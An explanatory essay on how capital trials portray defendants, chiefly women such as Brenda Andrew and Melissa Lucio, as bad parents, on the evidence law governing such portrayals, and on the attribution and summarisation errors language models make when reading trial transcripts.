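# Risks of characterising criminal defendants as bad parents when an AI model reads trial evidence in capital cases

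## What does a capital jury hear about the defendant as a parent?

In the United States, a capital trial is a criminal trial in which the defendant can receive a death sentence. Lawyers and witnesses in these trials often describe the defendant as a good or bad parent. Researchers and lawyers have begun to use artificial intelligence to read the trial records, and a model may repeat such a description as an established fact about the defendant without noting who said it, about whom and for what purpose.

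Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next and can therefore summarise a document or answer questions about it. A user gives the model a prompt, which contains an instruction and the text to work on. If the instruction is to choose among fixed categories, the model serves as a classifier and gives a passage a label, such as "portrays the defendant as a bad mother". The label describes only how the passage portrays her. In 2024 Wen-Yi and colleagues at Cornell University tested classifiers of this kind on eight capital trials to find biased language about defendants. They did not use the models to judge whether any defendant had in fact been a bad mother.

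### Two phases and one transcript

In the guilt phase of a capital trial, the jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime. If it convicts, a penalty phase follows, in which jurors usually choose between death and life imprisonment. The prosecution presents aggravating evidence, which supports a death sentence. Jurors generally cannot choose death unless they find at least one aggravating factor listed in law, such as killing for money or killing more than one person. The defence presents mitigating evidence, which supports a sentence other than death. The law does not restrict this evidence to a list, and it can cover almost anything about the defendant's life, from childhood illness to love for a son or daughter.

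Bad parenting is not one of the listed reasons for a death sentence. Mary Atwell's book *Wretched Sisters* examines the cases of eleven women whom states executed between 1976 and 2007. She told Prism, for *Women are executed for defying gender stereotypes in capital cases* (2020), that the factors the law allows "do not include being a bad mother", failing to keep a clean house or being unfaithful to a husband. But she found that prosecutors in the cases she reviewed commonly condemned women for such failings. A death sentence is therefore not a finding that the defendant was a bad parent, except where the crime itself was the abuse of a child.

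The court reporter's transcript of both phases records, in order, lawyers' questions, witnesses' answers, objections, the judge's rulings, and each side's opening and closing arguments. Witnesses' answers are evidence, but lawyers' questions and closing arguments are not, even though the closing arguments may well contain the most memorable sentences in the trial. A remark that the judge tells jurors to disregard normally stays in the transcript. Someone who reads the whole transcript can work out most of these distinctions from context, but a model given a single passage may have no way to do so.

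Testimony about bad parenting may also concern the defendant's own parents, because defence lawyers offer a violent or neglected childhood as mitigation. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Gender and Capital Punishment*, a summary of work by the Cornell law professor Sandra Babcock, the parents of Brittany Holberg, who is on death row in Texas, introduced her to drugs when she was a child. She became addicted and then did sex work to pay for drugs. The prosecutors told the jury that Holberg "chose the drugs" and asked where the mitigating evidence was. The same facts can therefore appear in one trial record both as harm done by the defendant's parents and as the defendant's own choices.

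### What the Cornell researchers counted

The fullest evidence on what juries hear about mothers comes from Babcock and others at the Cornell Center on the Death Penalty Worldwide. *Gender Matters* (Babcock, Greenfield and Adamson), published in the *Cardozo Law Review* in 2024 as *Women on Death Row in the United States*, covers 48 people who were sentenced to death between 1990 and 2022 and who presented as women at trial. They were nearly all the women on death row when the work began, so there is little risk that the sample is unrepresentative. The researchers read the relevant parts of the trial transcripts, the indictments, the jury instructions and, for 28 of the women, petitions that their lawyers filed after the first appeals.

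Of the 48 women in the study, 41 (85%) were mothers when they were arrested. Juries had convicted almost half of the 48 of killing a child in their care, and a fifth of killing an intimate partner. In the trials over a child's death, some evidence about how the defendant treated the child was bound to come in, because it was evidence of the crime. The harder cases are those where the killing had nothing to do with the defendant's children but the prosecutor brought them up anyway.

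Another of their figures may help explain why prosecutors do so. Of the 48 women, 71% had no earlier criminal conviction, and more than 90% had none for violence. Prosecutors seeking a death sentence often point to a violent record, which most of these defendants did not have. Prosecutors may rely partly on character instead, though this is a guess about motive that can't be confirmed from the figures alone.

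*Sex on Trial* (Greenfield and Babcock, 2026) lists the stereotypes that prosecutors most commonly invoke: women's "perceived failures as mothers", a scheming or manipulative nature, and sexual deviance. The list comes from *Gendered Capital Punishment* (Babcock, 2025), which covers the same cases. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary of the 2025 article describes attacks on women's worth as mothers, "even when irrelevant to the crime", as one of three dominant approaches in these prosecutions.

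The phrase "among the most common" ranks the parenting theme but does not give its frequency. Greenfield and Babcock do give a frequency for sexualising evidence, such as testimony about a defendant's partners or underwear, which prosecutors introduced in 71% of the cases. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to motherhood, and a worse one to treat the 85% of women who were mothers as the share whom prosecutors attacked as mothers. Experienced readers of all these transcripts met the parenting theme repeatedly, which is valuable evidence, but it does not establish the odds that a prosecutor will raise the theme in any particular trial.

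Those readers are also advocates. Babcock and colleagues disclose that together they have represented eighteen women sentenced to death in the United States, Malawi, Tanzania and Kenya. Greenfield and Babcock are counsel for Brenda Andrew, an Oklahoma prisoner who has challenged similar evidence before the Supreme Court. Their advocacy does little to undermine a figure like 85%, which anyone with the transcripts could check. It matters more in judging whether a prosecutor's remark was a stereotype or a fair comment on the evidence, since a prosecutor reading the same page might honestly disagree.

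Another limitation is that all 48 women received death sentences. Without the trials of women whom juries spared, there is no way to tell whether the bad-mother argument makes a death sentence more likely or whether prosecutors make it just as often in cases that end in life imprisonment.

At the start of 2024, there were 52 women on death row, slightly more than 2% of all prisoners there. By November 5, 2026, 38 women had active death sentences, including seven transgender women, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Current List of Women on Death Row*, which relies on the Cornell center's count. That day, Governor Gavin Newsom moved to commute the death sentences of all 548 people facing execution in California to life without parole, as CalMatters reported in *What Gavin Newsom’s commutations mean for the death penalty in the U.S.* (2026). The state's Supreme Court must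 first review clemency for prisoners with more than one felony conviction, and ten of the 38 women are Californians awaiting that review.

### Chivalry and the evil woman

Legal scholars have two main theories about women and the death penalty, which explain different things. The chivalry theory is meant to explain why so few women are on death row. Its proponents argue that judges, jurors and governors are reluctant to execute women because they see them as weak, passive and in need of protection. Victor Streib, the scholar most associated with this view, suggested that mitigating evidence may touch "a particularly soft spot" when the defendant is female, and that jurors may assume a woman who committed a crime with a man did so out of devotion to him.

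The evil woman theory tries to explain why some women are still sentenced to death. Its proponents hold that a woman who violates the role expected of women loses the protection other women enjoy, and that jurors then punish her for the violation as well as the crime. Under the chivalry theory, motherhood gives jurors a reason for mercy. A prosecutor who persuades them that the defendant is a bad mother removes that reason and, if the evil woman theory is right, may also give them a reason for a harsher sentence.

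Elizabeth Rapaport, a legal scholar, doubts both the chivalry theory and the evil woman theory. She attributes the small numbers to the fact that women seldom commit the kinds of murder punishable by death, such as killing a stranger or killing during a robbery or rape. Women who kill mostly kill people they know. Streib largely accepted this explanation in an article he and Rapaport wrote together, though he still thought chivalry played some part. Rapaport also looked at the women executed between 1930 and 1987 and found that their stories resembled those of condemned men, which she took as evidence against the evil woman theory.

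Babcock and colleagues have a good reply to that last point. Rapaport worked from the summaries of facts in appeal court decisions, which often leave out the language that lawyers used in front of the jury, so they are a poor place to look for bias in that language. But Babcock and colleagues endorse neither the chivalry theory nor the evil woman theory. They accept that women get lighter sentences than men in many non-capital cases, though much of that research concerns minor offences, and they think nobody has shown the same for capital murder. They also object that the chivalry theory overlooks race, and quote the law professor Linda Ammons, who wrote that "Black women have never been placed on a pedestal." They call the evil woman theory overly simplistic because a death sentence also depends on the prosecutor's decision to seek one, on how well the defence presents its mitigating evidence,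 and on other kinds of discrimination.

This dispute is about outcomes. The transcripts are direct evidence for the narrower claim that prosecutors make bad-mother arguments to juries, and one can accept that claim without settling the dispute.

### Kerry Dalton and Melissa Lucio

A San Diego County court sentenced Kerry Dalton to death. She had five children, all of them raised by other people. Poggio (2025), in *Death Row Case Offers Window Into Prosecutors' Gender Bias*, reports that the prosecutor told the jury in closing argument, "Nothing will turn this woman around, not even carrying her own child," and a little later, "That's the type of person to be punished."

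The argument moves from a pregnancy to a prediction that Dalton will never change, and then to a type of person who deserves to die. Lawyers call such material character evidence, meaning evidence about what kind of person the defendant is rather than what the defendant did on the occasion charged. Inferring a lasting trait from particular acts is called a character inference, and here it is weak. Other people may raise a woman's children because she is indifferent, but also because of poverty, addiction, illness, prison, or her own view that they would be safer elsewhere. Dalton is one of the ten Californians whose clemency the state's Supreme Court has yet to review.

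In Melissa Lucio's case, the alleged bad parenting is the alleged crime. A Texas jury convicted Lucio in 2008 of the capital murder of her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, who had died of severe head injuries. Prosecutors attributed the injuries to abuse. Lucio's lawyers attribute them to an accidental fall down a steep staircase two days before Mariah died, according to Vertuno's *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026). Describing Lucio as the mother who beat her daughter to death therefore restates the prosecution's case, and the description is false if her lawyers are right.

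The investigators decided early that the injuries came from abuse. Poggio recounts that police relied on a doctor's statement to that effect and used it to press Lucio for a confession, which she gave after repeated questioning involving five male investigators. Valena Beety, a law professor at Indiana University, told Poggio that Lucio was herself a survivor of domestic violence and that this made her more likely to give in to pressure.

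In 2022, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Lucio's execution two days before it was due and ordered a review. The original trial judge, Arturo Nelson, concluded in a 62-page ruling in 2024 that Lucio was "actually innocent". He also found that the state had suppressed evidence (Runnels, *Lower court’s findings on Melissa Lucio’s innocence struck down*, 2026). On September 24, 2026, the Court of Criminal Appeals rejected these conclusions by five votes to four. The majority declined to adopt any of Nelson's findings, calling them "often unsupported" and saying they reflected only Lucio's interpretation of the evidence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The court also held that Lucio had not shown that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the outcome (Ardary, *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio’s bid for new trial*, 2026). Lucio's lawyers,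 who plan to go to the federal courts, complained that the court had ruled this way "despite agreement of all parties" (*Melissa Lucio Attorney Statement*, 2026).

The conviction therefore stands, and judges who have studied the case closely disagree about whether there was a crime. Anyone who asks a model what kind of mother Lucio was, and gives it only the 2008 trial transcript, leaves out the later evidence and every ruling on it.

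### Are fathers treated the same way?

The Cornell figures cannot show whether prosecutors talk about bad fathers less often than bad mothers, or differently, because Babcock and colleagues chose to study women without a comparison group of men. That design was reasonable for their purposes, since they wanted to see how women experience the system as women rather than measure them against men's experience.

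Fathers can face this kind of evidence too. A Texas jury convicted Robert Roberson in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki. The case against him included a diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome, the theory that a particular set of injuries shows that someone shook a child violently. That theory has since been discredited as a basis for such convictions. Roberson's manner at the hospital also counted against him because people there thought he showed too little feeling for a father whose child was dying. Prosecutors invited a similar inference in Brenda Andrew's trial when they told jurors that she "wasn't emotional" a few hours after her husband's death.

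Roberson is still on death row. The Court of Criminal Appeals paused his execution, which was set for October 2025, and told the trial court in Anderson County to reconsider the evidence. On December 4, 2026, according to KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing*, his lawyers notified the trial court that a similar Texas prosecution, against Chandler Horak, was dismissed in September. They hope the court will set dates for an evidentiary hearing.

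Roberson resembles Lucio more than Dalton because his alleged failure as a parent, like hers, was the killing itself. To test whether prosecutors hold mothers to a stricter standard, we would need cases of fathers who, like Dalton, had children raised by other people, and a count of how often prosecutors mentioned this to the jury deciding between life and death. I would guess that they mention it less often for fathers than for mothers, but no count supports a guess either way.

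According to National Registry of Exonerations figures cited by Poggio, about 73% of women exonerated in the past three decades had been convicted of crimes that never happened, compared with 37% of men. Beety blames a mixture of faulty science and gender bias, citing Kristine Bunch, who spent 17 years in an Indiana prison after investigators attributed the fire that killed her three-year-old son to arson. A court reversed her conviction in 2012 after fire science had advanced, and Beety believes testimony portraying Bunch as a bad mother had helped to convict her. But the registry's percentages cover all offences and don't isolate the cause of the gap. Women imprisoned for killings may more often have been looking after a child who died, which alone could produce part of it.

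### The good mother

Defence lawyers use stereotypes too. Greenfield and Babcock find that they frequently present women as nurturing caretakers, which makes sense if they hope Streib is right about jurors' soft spots. A single transcript can therefore portray the same defendant as both a devoted mother and a heartless one, with each side using its portrait to persuade the jury. The tactic is also risky, because asking jurors to spare a woman as a good mother accepts that her mothering bears on whether she should live, and so gives the prosecutor a strong reason to dispute that she is one.

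Jurors may hear at length about how a woman treated her children but very little about any abuse by her husband. Babcock and colleagues found that 96% of the 48 women had survived gender-based violence, and they treat their data on abuse as a minimum because defence lawyers often fail to gather or present such evidence.

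## When does the law count such evidence as unfair?

No American rule of evidence bans testimony about parenting as such. Judges look at what the lawyer wants the jury to conclude from it, so the same testimony can be proper in one trial and improper in another. The testimony must first be relevant, which means it must make some fact at issue more or less likely. Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence then limit its use. Most capital trials take place in state courts, where the federal rules don't apply, but most states, including Oklahoma and Texas, have adopted rules that closely resemble them.

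### Character and unfair prejudice

Rule 404 bars character evidence when a lawyer offers it to show that someone acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. A prosecutor may not prove a shooting by arguing that the defendant is callous and that callous people shoot, or by describing callous acts and leaving jurors to draw that conclusion. Character does tell us something about conduct, but the worry is that jurors will give it far more weight than it deserves, or will convict a person they dislike on evidence that would not otherwise persuade them.

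Two of the rule's exceptions matter a lot for evidence about parenting. A prosecutor may introduce a past act for a purpose other than showing character, such as proving motive, intent, or that a death was not an accident. Defendants may present evidence of their own good character if the trait is relevant to the charge, but doing so lets the prosecutor respond with contrary evidence, which lawyers call "opening the door".

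Even if Rule 404 allows evidence, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Nearly all prosecution evidence damages the defendant, so damage alone is not unfair. The drafters' note to the rule defines unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, the jury hears the evidence in a close case. A judge who admits it can also give a limiting instruction, telling jurors to use the evidence for one purpose, such as motive, and to disregard what it suggests about character.

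### Why the penalty phase admits more

Jurors may legitimately consider character in the penalty phase, because they are deciding what sentence the defendant deserves. The Supreme Court held in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) that the judge or jury choosing the sentence must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record that the defence offers as a reason to spare the defendant's life. Four years later, in *Eddings v. Oklahoma*, it set aside the death sentence of a man who, at 16, had killed a police officer, because the trial judge had refused to consider his violent upbringing.

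The Constitution protects the defence's right to present evidence that the defendant had bad parents, but it gives prosecutors no matching right to prove that the defendant was a bad parent. States differ in how much prosecutors may present beyond the listed aggravating factors, though prosecutors can generally answer what the defence has said. In federal capital cases, the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply to the penalty phase, but the judge may still exclude information if the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its value. The ordinary rule requires the danger to outweigh the value "substantially", so exclusion is a little easier here.

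The same jury usually decides guilt and then the sentence, so at sentencing it still remembers what it heard about the defendant during the guilt phase, including anything it should not have heard.

### One neighbour's testimony, two victims

Suppose a woman is on trial for shooting a colleague. A neighbour is ready to testify that the woman ignored her two children, left them alone most evenings and did not come when they cried. The judge should exclude this testimony from the guilt phase because it is relevant to the shooting only through an inference about her character: she neglected her children, so she is heartless, so she is the sort of person who would kill. The prosecutor might have a better argument if the woman left the children alone on the evenings when she was following the colleague home, because her absences would then help to show planning. But the prosecutor would need only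 the dates and times for that, so a careful judge would still exclude the testimony about the children crying.

If the jury convicts the defendant, the neighbour's testimony, which was inadmissible in the guilt phase, still proves none of the usual aggravating factors. But if the defence then calls the defendant's sister to say that the defendant is a devoted mother and that her children need her, the same testimony contradicts a claim the defence has made, and many judges would let the jury hear it.

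Now suppose that the victim is one of the two children. If the charge is that the child died because she failed to feed or look after it, the neglect is the crime, and Rule 404 does not exclude the testimony. If the charge is that she beat the child to death, the testimony is harder to classify. Neglecting a child and hitting one are different acts, and a juror who infers the second from the first is again relying on an idea of what kind of mother she is. The prosecutor might instead offer the neighbour's testimony to show who was in charge of the child that week, or that the mother knew of an injury and did nothing. The judge would have to weigh that purpose under Rule 403, in a trial where jurors are likely to be angry already. In the penalty phase, jurors may consider how the child died, and her earlier treatment of that child will often be part of the account. Her neglect of the surviving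 child would need a separate justification.

### The trial of Brenda Andrew

Brenda Andrew's estranged husband, Rob, came to her house in Oklahoma City on November 20, 2001, to collect their two children for Thanksgiving. She asked him into the garage to light the furnace, and someone shot him there twice with a shotgun. She had a bullet wound in her arm and said that two masked men had attacked them. Before the funeral, she left for Mexico with the children and James Pavatt, a life insurance agent with whom she was having an affair. Pavatt had helped Rob set up a policy worth about $800,000. Authorities arrested the couple in February 2002 as they tried to re-enter the United States. Judge Bacharach (2026) and a colleague who wrote separately recount these facts from the trial record in *Andrew v. Tinsley*.

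Prosecutors tried Brenda Andrew and James Pavatt separately, and each received a death sentence. Pavatt confessed that he and another man had killed Rob Andrew and denied that Brenda was involved, according to NC Criminal Law's *Case Summary* (2025). Inquisitr's *Oklahoma executes James Pavatt, 73, for killing Rob Andrew* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was telling Oklahoma's parole board that he had been "manipulated by Brenda" and had not shot anyone, and that the state executed him on November 12.

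At Andrew's trial in 2004, two former lovers testified about their affairs with her, and one of them described her short skirts and low-cut tops. Other witnesses described a tight dress that showed her cleavage and said she had changed her hair colour to suit a man's taste, and one recalled someone at a restaurant calling her a "hoochie". In his guilt-phase closing argument, a prosecutor held up thong underwear from her suitcase and asked whether a grieving widow would wear it. He also called her a "slut puppy".

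The evidence about her as a mother has attracted less attention, but there was plenty of it. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by Mills, Sutton and colleagues, is her lawyers' January 2024 request for Supreme Court review, and it collects this evidence with references to the transcript. It is one side's account, though anyone with the transcript can check the quotations. Prosecutors brought out testimony that her home was "filthy". A witness said that her big, rolled hair was the opposite of how other mothers looked. The prosecution also treated her children reading a murder mystery as a sign that she was not a good mother.

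On the last day, during the penalty phase, a prosecutor asked one witness at least nine times what a "good mother" would do. He or she asked whether a good mother would take her children to Mexico four days after their father's murder, keep them from his funeral, have them write book reports on murder mysteries, or kill their father. The witness refused to agree that Andrew was a bad mother.

These questions differ greatly in what they could prove. The journey to Mexico was evidence of flight, and the jury had properly heard about it in the guilt phase. The question about killing the children's father restated the verdict as a criticism of her parenting. The book reports had no evident bearing on the murder or on what kind of mother she was. Asking the questions one after another encouraged the jury to treat everything they covered as the same kind of failure.

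Andrew's lawyers objected more than 150 times to evidence and argument of this sort, and the judge overruled most of the objections. The judge said that the state was using the sexual evidence "only as it relates to her ability to manipulate men". That reason fits poorly with Rule 404. Her influence over Pavatt was relevant because the prosecution's theory was that she had drawn him into a murder plot. But using evidence that she manipulated other men to suggest that she manipulated Pavatt is close to a textbook character inference.

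### From Oklahoma to the Supreme Court

Prosecutors had alleged three aggravating factors against Andrew, none of which concerned how she treated her children. Judge Lewis listed them in the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' 2007 opinion: that the killing was for money, that it was especially cruel, and that Andrew would probably remain a violent threat to society.

The majority of that court wrote that it was "struggling to find any relevance" in much of the evidence, other than to show her character. The state agreed that most of it was irrelevant. The court found some of the disputed evidence relevant, including the affairs and the underwear. It still upheld the conviction and sentence because it considered the proof of guilt overwhelming and the errors therefore harmless.

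Two of the five judges disagreed. Judge Chapel would have reversed both the conviction and the sentence. Judge Johnson accepted that the errors had not affected the guilty verdict but would have ordered a new sentencing. She said a pattern of evidence had no purpose except to "hammer home" that Andrew was "a bad wife, a bad mother, and a bad woman", and thought it had trivialised the value of Andrew's life in the jurors' minds. I think her distinction between guilt and sentence is the most useful one any judge has drawn in the case.

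Andrew then turned to the federal courts through habeas corpus, a procedure prisoners use to challenge the lawfulness of a conviction or sentence. Under a 1996 federal statute, a prisoner challenging a state court's decision on a question of law must show that it was contrary to clearly established Supreme Court precedent, or applied that precedent so badly that no fair-minded judge could agree with it. Showing that the state court was wrong is not enough. In 2023 the federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, rejected Andrew's claim by two votes to one, holding that no Supreme Court precedent clearly established a rule against evidence like this.

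The Supreme Court reversed that conclusion on January 21, 2025, by seven votes to two. In its unsigned opinion, the Court began by noting the time the state had spent on Andrew's sex life and "her failings as a mother and wife" (quoted in *SCOTUS Reverses Denial of Capital Habeas Relief*, 2025). The justices were describing what the prosecution had tried to prove, though out of context the phrase could be mistaken for their own finding. They held that, when Oklahoma's court ruled, it was already clear law that mistakenly admitting unduly prejudicial evidence can make a trial so unfair that it violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Justice Alito wrote a separate concurrence, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented (SCOTUSblog's *Andrew v. White*).

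The Supreme Court sent Andrew's case back to the Tenth Circuit without finding the trial unfair. It told the Tenth Circuit to consider how relevant the evidence was to the charges and sentencing factors, how much prejudice it caused, and whether the trial judge had given any instruction that reduced the harm. A due process claim is also much harder to win than a Rule 403 objection. Under Rule 403, a trial judge decides whether to admit one piece of evidence. A due process claim succeeds only if the evidence made the whole trial fundamentally unfair, and in habeas the prisoner must also show that no fair-minded judge could disagree.

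### The Tenth Circuit's second refusal

On January 13, 2026, a three-judge panel again refused relief. Judge Bacharach wrote the opinion. He had dissented in Andrew's favour in 2023, writing that the state portrayed her as "a scarlet woman, a modern Jezebel". His dissent had combined the sexual evidence with two other kinds of error, the exclusion of defence witnesses and a police interview conducted without the required warnings. In 2026 the panel held that only the claim about sexual and stereotyping evidence remained, which probably explains much of his change of position.

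The panel also narrowed the evidence, considering only the ten passages of testimony that Andrew's lawyers had cited to the Oklahoma court and the argument about the underwear. One passage was a remark by Pavatt that Andrew's children were "well-trained" to hide the affair. The panel excluded the "slut puppy" remark because her lawyers had not raised it in the state appeal. For the sentencing phase, it did consider the prosecutor's argument that Andrew was a poor mother because she had men over with her children in the house.

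The panel agreed that much of the evidence was irrelevant to guilt. But it distinguished the case from *Buck v. Davis* (2017), in which a psychologist told jurors that being Black made the defendant more likely to be dangerous, and dangerousness was what they had to decide. It reasoned that the stereotypes about Andrew did not coincide with the central question in her case, which was whether she had conspired to kill her husband. It thought the strength of the other evidence also made up for the trial judge's refusal to give a limiting instruction.

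On August 14, 2026, the full Tenth Circuit denied Andrew's request to rehear the case (*Andrew v. Tinsley*, 2026). Only Judge Richard Federico published a dissent. He objected that the panel should have looked at the whole record, since Oklahoma's court had to review all of it to check that passion or prejudice had not produced the death sentence. He also thought the panel had the test for unfairness backwards. In his view, irrelevant evidence is dangerous because it draws jurors away from the central question, so being far from that question hardly makes it safe. He asked how Andrew could lose on some evidence because it was too relevant and on the rest because it was not relevant enough.

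Federico has the stronger argument, at least on the sentence. Jurors may well think that bad mothering counts when they decide whether a defendant deserves to die. The panel itself said that the description of Andrew as a poor mother "concerned a sentencing issue". The stereotype therefore did bear on the jury's decision about the sentence, and the panel needed another reason to find it harmless.

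Andrew petitioned the Supreme Court again on September 25, 2026. Five groups filed supporting briefs on October 29 (Death Penalty Information Center, *Diverse Amici File Briefs in Support of Brenda Andrew*, 2026). One of them, Fair and Just Prosecution, which works with reform-minded prosecutors, argued that the prosecutors had abandoned their duty to seek justice (Fair and Just Prosecution, *FJP Urges Supreme Court to Confront Prosecutorial Misconduct and Gender Bias*, 2026). The justices were likely to consider the petition at their private conference on December 4 (Rose, *Oklahoma’s only woman on death row says gender bias tainted trial*, 2026). They had announced no decision by December 5.

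### Motive, rebuttal and proof of guilt

Motive is one reason the case for leaving the conviction and sentence alone is stronger than a list of the prosecutors' worst remarks would suggest. No one could explain this murder without mentioning Andrew's affair with Pavatt, and Oklahoma's court thought her two earlier affairs were also relevant to motive and intent. James Higgins, one of those earlier lovers, testified that Andrew had said she hated Rob and wished he were dead. The children were also part of the alleged motive. A woman who met Andrew in jail testified that Andrew had admitted killing Rob with Pavatt for "the money, the kids, and each other".

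This justifies only some of the evidence. Jurors could have heard what Andrew told Higgins, and that he had been her lover, without hearing about motels and sex in cars. Mills and colleagues note that she had stopped seeing him more than six months before the murder and that the other affair had ended years earlier. The 2026 panel was willing to assume that both affairs were irrelevant. A wish to keep the children is a possible motive for killing their father. But a mother may want sole custody whether she is a good parent or a bad one, so that motive does not make the state of the house or the children's reading material any more relevant.

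The best argument for allowing the parenting evidence is that it rebutted the defence's own claims. In the penalty phase, Andrew's lawyer told jurors that she was "a good mother" who loved her children and that her execution would take away their only remaining parent. Bacharach reasoned that because the defence had raised the issue, a fair-minded judge could reject the claim of unfair prejudice. It would be odd to let the defence praise a defendant's mothering but bar the prosecution from responding.

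But the subject came up long before the penalty phase. Federico's dissent in the Tenth Circuit quotes a prosecutor asking Higgins, an early guilt-phase witness, whether a good mother invites boyfriends over "with the children in the home". The question followed the defence's cross-examination of Higgins, so the defence may have raised Andrew's mothering first. Even if it had, her mothering had little to do with whether she arranged a shooting. Rebuttal evidence should also address the other side's claim. Evidence that Andrew manipulated her daughter would address the claim that she was a good mother, but evidence that she had affairs is much less relevant to whether she loved her children or whether they needed her alive.

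The Constitution protects a defendant's right to ask for mercy as a parent. If doing so lets the prosecutor bring in every supposed failing as a wife and mother, some defendants will find the right too risky to use. Judges should limit the prosecutor's reply to evidence that answers the defendant's claim, and it is doubtful that anyone did so here.

The state's case is strongest on the proof of guilt. The panel listed 24 pieces of evidence in addition to the state court's summary. Andrew had said she would see Rob dead. She and Pavatt had forged his signature to gain control of the insurance policy, and had already tried to kill him by cutting his car's brake lines. Eight days before the shooting, she had used a target range and left behind shotgun shells of the same gauge as those that killed him. Experts for both sides testified that the wound in her arm was staged. Her lawyers maintain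 that she is innocent and say that DNA testing has since disproved testimony about whose blood was on her clothes. But in the latest round before the Tenth Circuit, they did not challenge the strength of the listed evidence.

Federico replied that the courts should ask whether anyone can be confident that the jury reached its decisions on the proper evidence, not simply whether it would have convicted her anyway. That reply will not persuade everybody on guilt, since the jury had ample proper reasons to convict. At oral argument in 2017, the state's lawyer accepted that enough harmful and irrelevant evidence could make a trial unfair even when the case for guilt was very strong, but said that this trial had not reached that point.

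Strong proof of guilt matters much less to the sentence. An Oklahoma jury that finds an aggravating factor must still weigh it against the mitigating evidence, and it may not impose death if the mitigation outweighs the aggravation. Proof that Andrew killed for insurance money would not help the jury decide how much weight to give her love for her children. Federico pointed out that the panel had not discussed this weighing. Judge Johnson had seen the problem in 2007, when she voted to keep the conviction and throw out the sentence.

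The judges in this dispute asked whether prosecutors should have portrayed Andrew to the jury as a bad mother, and how much harm this did. No court decided whether the accusation was true, because none had to. The label used by the Cornell classifiers is more limited still, since it can apply to a passage whether or not the accusation is true and whether or not the judge was right to allow it.

### Experiments with mock jurors

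The judges disagreed about how the evidence affected the jurors, but cited no experiments on this. The panel inferred from the strength of the other evidence that the harm was limited. Nathalie Greenfield, one of Andrew's lawyers, told Rose that it was impossible to think the portrayal had no impact. The only scientific articles listed in the petition by Mills and colleagues concern emotional numbness after trauma, which might explain why Andrew seemed calm after the shooting. They do not address how jurors react to a defendant portrayed as a bad mother.

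Psychologists can study such reactions with mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a trial and then give a verdict or a sentence. There is little experimental evidence on parenting in particular, and no reliable estimate of how much a bad-mother argument changes verdicts or raises the chance of a death sentence.

A direct test would randomly assign volunteers to read different versions of one murder case in which the victim was not the defendant's child. One version would include testimony that the defendant neglected her children, and another would omit it. A second pair of versions would describe a father instead, to test whether volunteers judge mothers more harshly than fathers for the same conduct.

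Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of volunteers would vote for death without the parenting testimony and 50% with it, a difference that would be worrying in a real courtroom. Researchers would need about 390 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A study with 50 people per version could easily miss the effect, so a null result from it would not be reassuring.

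The volunteers would also have to resemble a capital jury, so the researchers would need to exclude people who could never vote for death, as judges do. Real jurors also deliberate, and in most states with the death penalty a single juror can prevent a death sentence. A shift of ten percentage points in private votes could therefore produce a larger or smaller shift in actual sentences, depending on how well holdouts resist pressure from the other jurors. And a volunteer who reads two sentences about neglected children has been exposed to much less than Andrew's jury, which heard weeks of testimony.

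## How does a model get from a line of testimony to "bad parent"?

A language model may have even less context than a volunteer in such an experiment. The Cornell classifiers processed a trial ten sentences at a time, without the judge's rulings or earlier witnesses' testimony. To apply their label, "bad mother", carefully, a person would have to answer five separate questions: whether the passage is about parenting; whose parenting it describes; who is speaking, and whether the speaker asserts the claim, asks about it or denies it; whether the words report a fact of the crime or make a value judgement; and whether they support any conclusion about the person. A model can get any of these wrong and still produce a fluent answer.

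### The wrong subject and the wrong parent

Family words don't reliably show that a passage is about parenting. In the trial of a woman accused of killing her daughter, a witness might say that she drove her daughter's car to the bank. The sentence mentions a mother and a child but isn't about how she raised her. Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues report in *Automate or Assist?* (2024) that their bad-mother classifier flagged several passages that lawyers on the team rejected as unrelated to the theme.

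Other flagged passages described bad parenting by someone other than the defendant. In one, apparently from a defence lawyer's opening statement, the lawyer told jurors they would hear that the defendant's parents beat each other and their children and disappeared for days at a time. They left the defendant in charge of her brothers and sisters from a very early age, and she took blame and beatings to protect them. The lawyer called her "a mother to her siblings". The classifier flagged this as a bad-mother passage. The graduate assistant who first read the transcript had not, and the lawyers agreed with the assistant.

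This is an attribution error, a mistake about who is speaking or whom a passage describes. It is particularly bad in a capital case because the parents' violence is mitigating evidence, and if the passage portrays her as a mother at all, it is as a good one in terrible conditions. Anyone who read the flag as a criticism of her parenting would turn a defence argument into a prosecution argument.

### Questions, denials and reported speech

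Much of a trial transcript consists of lawyers' questions, which often contain the lawyers' own claims. The Ninth Circuit's *6.7 What is Not Evidence*, a model instruction for federal juries, states that the questions are not evidence but that jurors need them to understand the answers. Suppose a prosecutor asks whether the defendant left her children alone at night and the witness answers "No". The evidence is that she did not, as far as this witness knew. A summary that reads "the witness discussed the defendant leaving her children alone" repeats the accusation but omits the witness's denial.

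*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors like this in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Human annotators checked for errors such as crediting a remark to the wrong speaker or turning a question into a statement. They found that 20.8% of the summaries presented something a speaker had merely said as though it were true, an error the researchers call viewpoint distortion. The researchers consider it tolerable when little is at stake. In a summary of a capital trial, it would turn "the neighbour testified that she neglected her children" into "she neglected her children". A trial is probably harder to summarise correctly than the conversations in the study, which had only two speakers, neither trying to win a case, and at most 20 turns.

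Some questions take the accusation for granted. If a lawyer asks when the defendant stopped leaving her children alone, the witness cannot give a date without accepting that the defendant used to do it. Language models have trouble rejecting false assumptions of this kind, at least in political scenarios, according to *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025).

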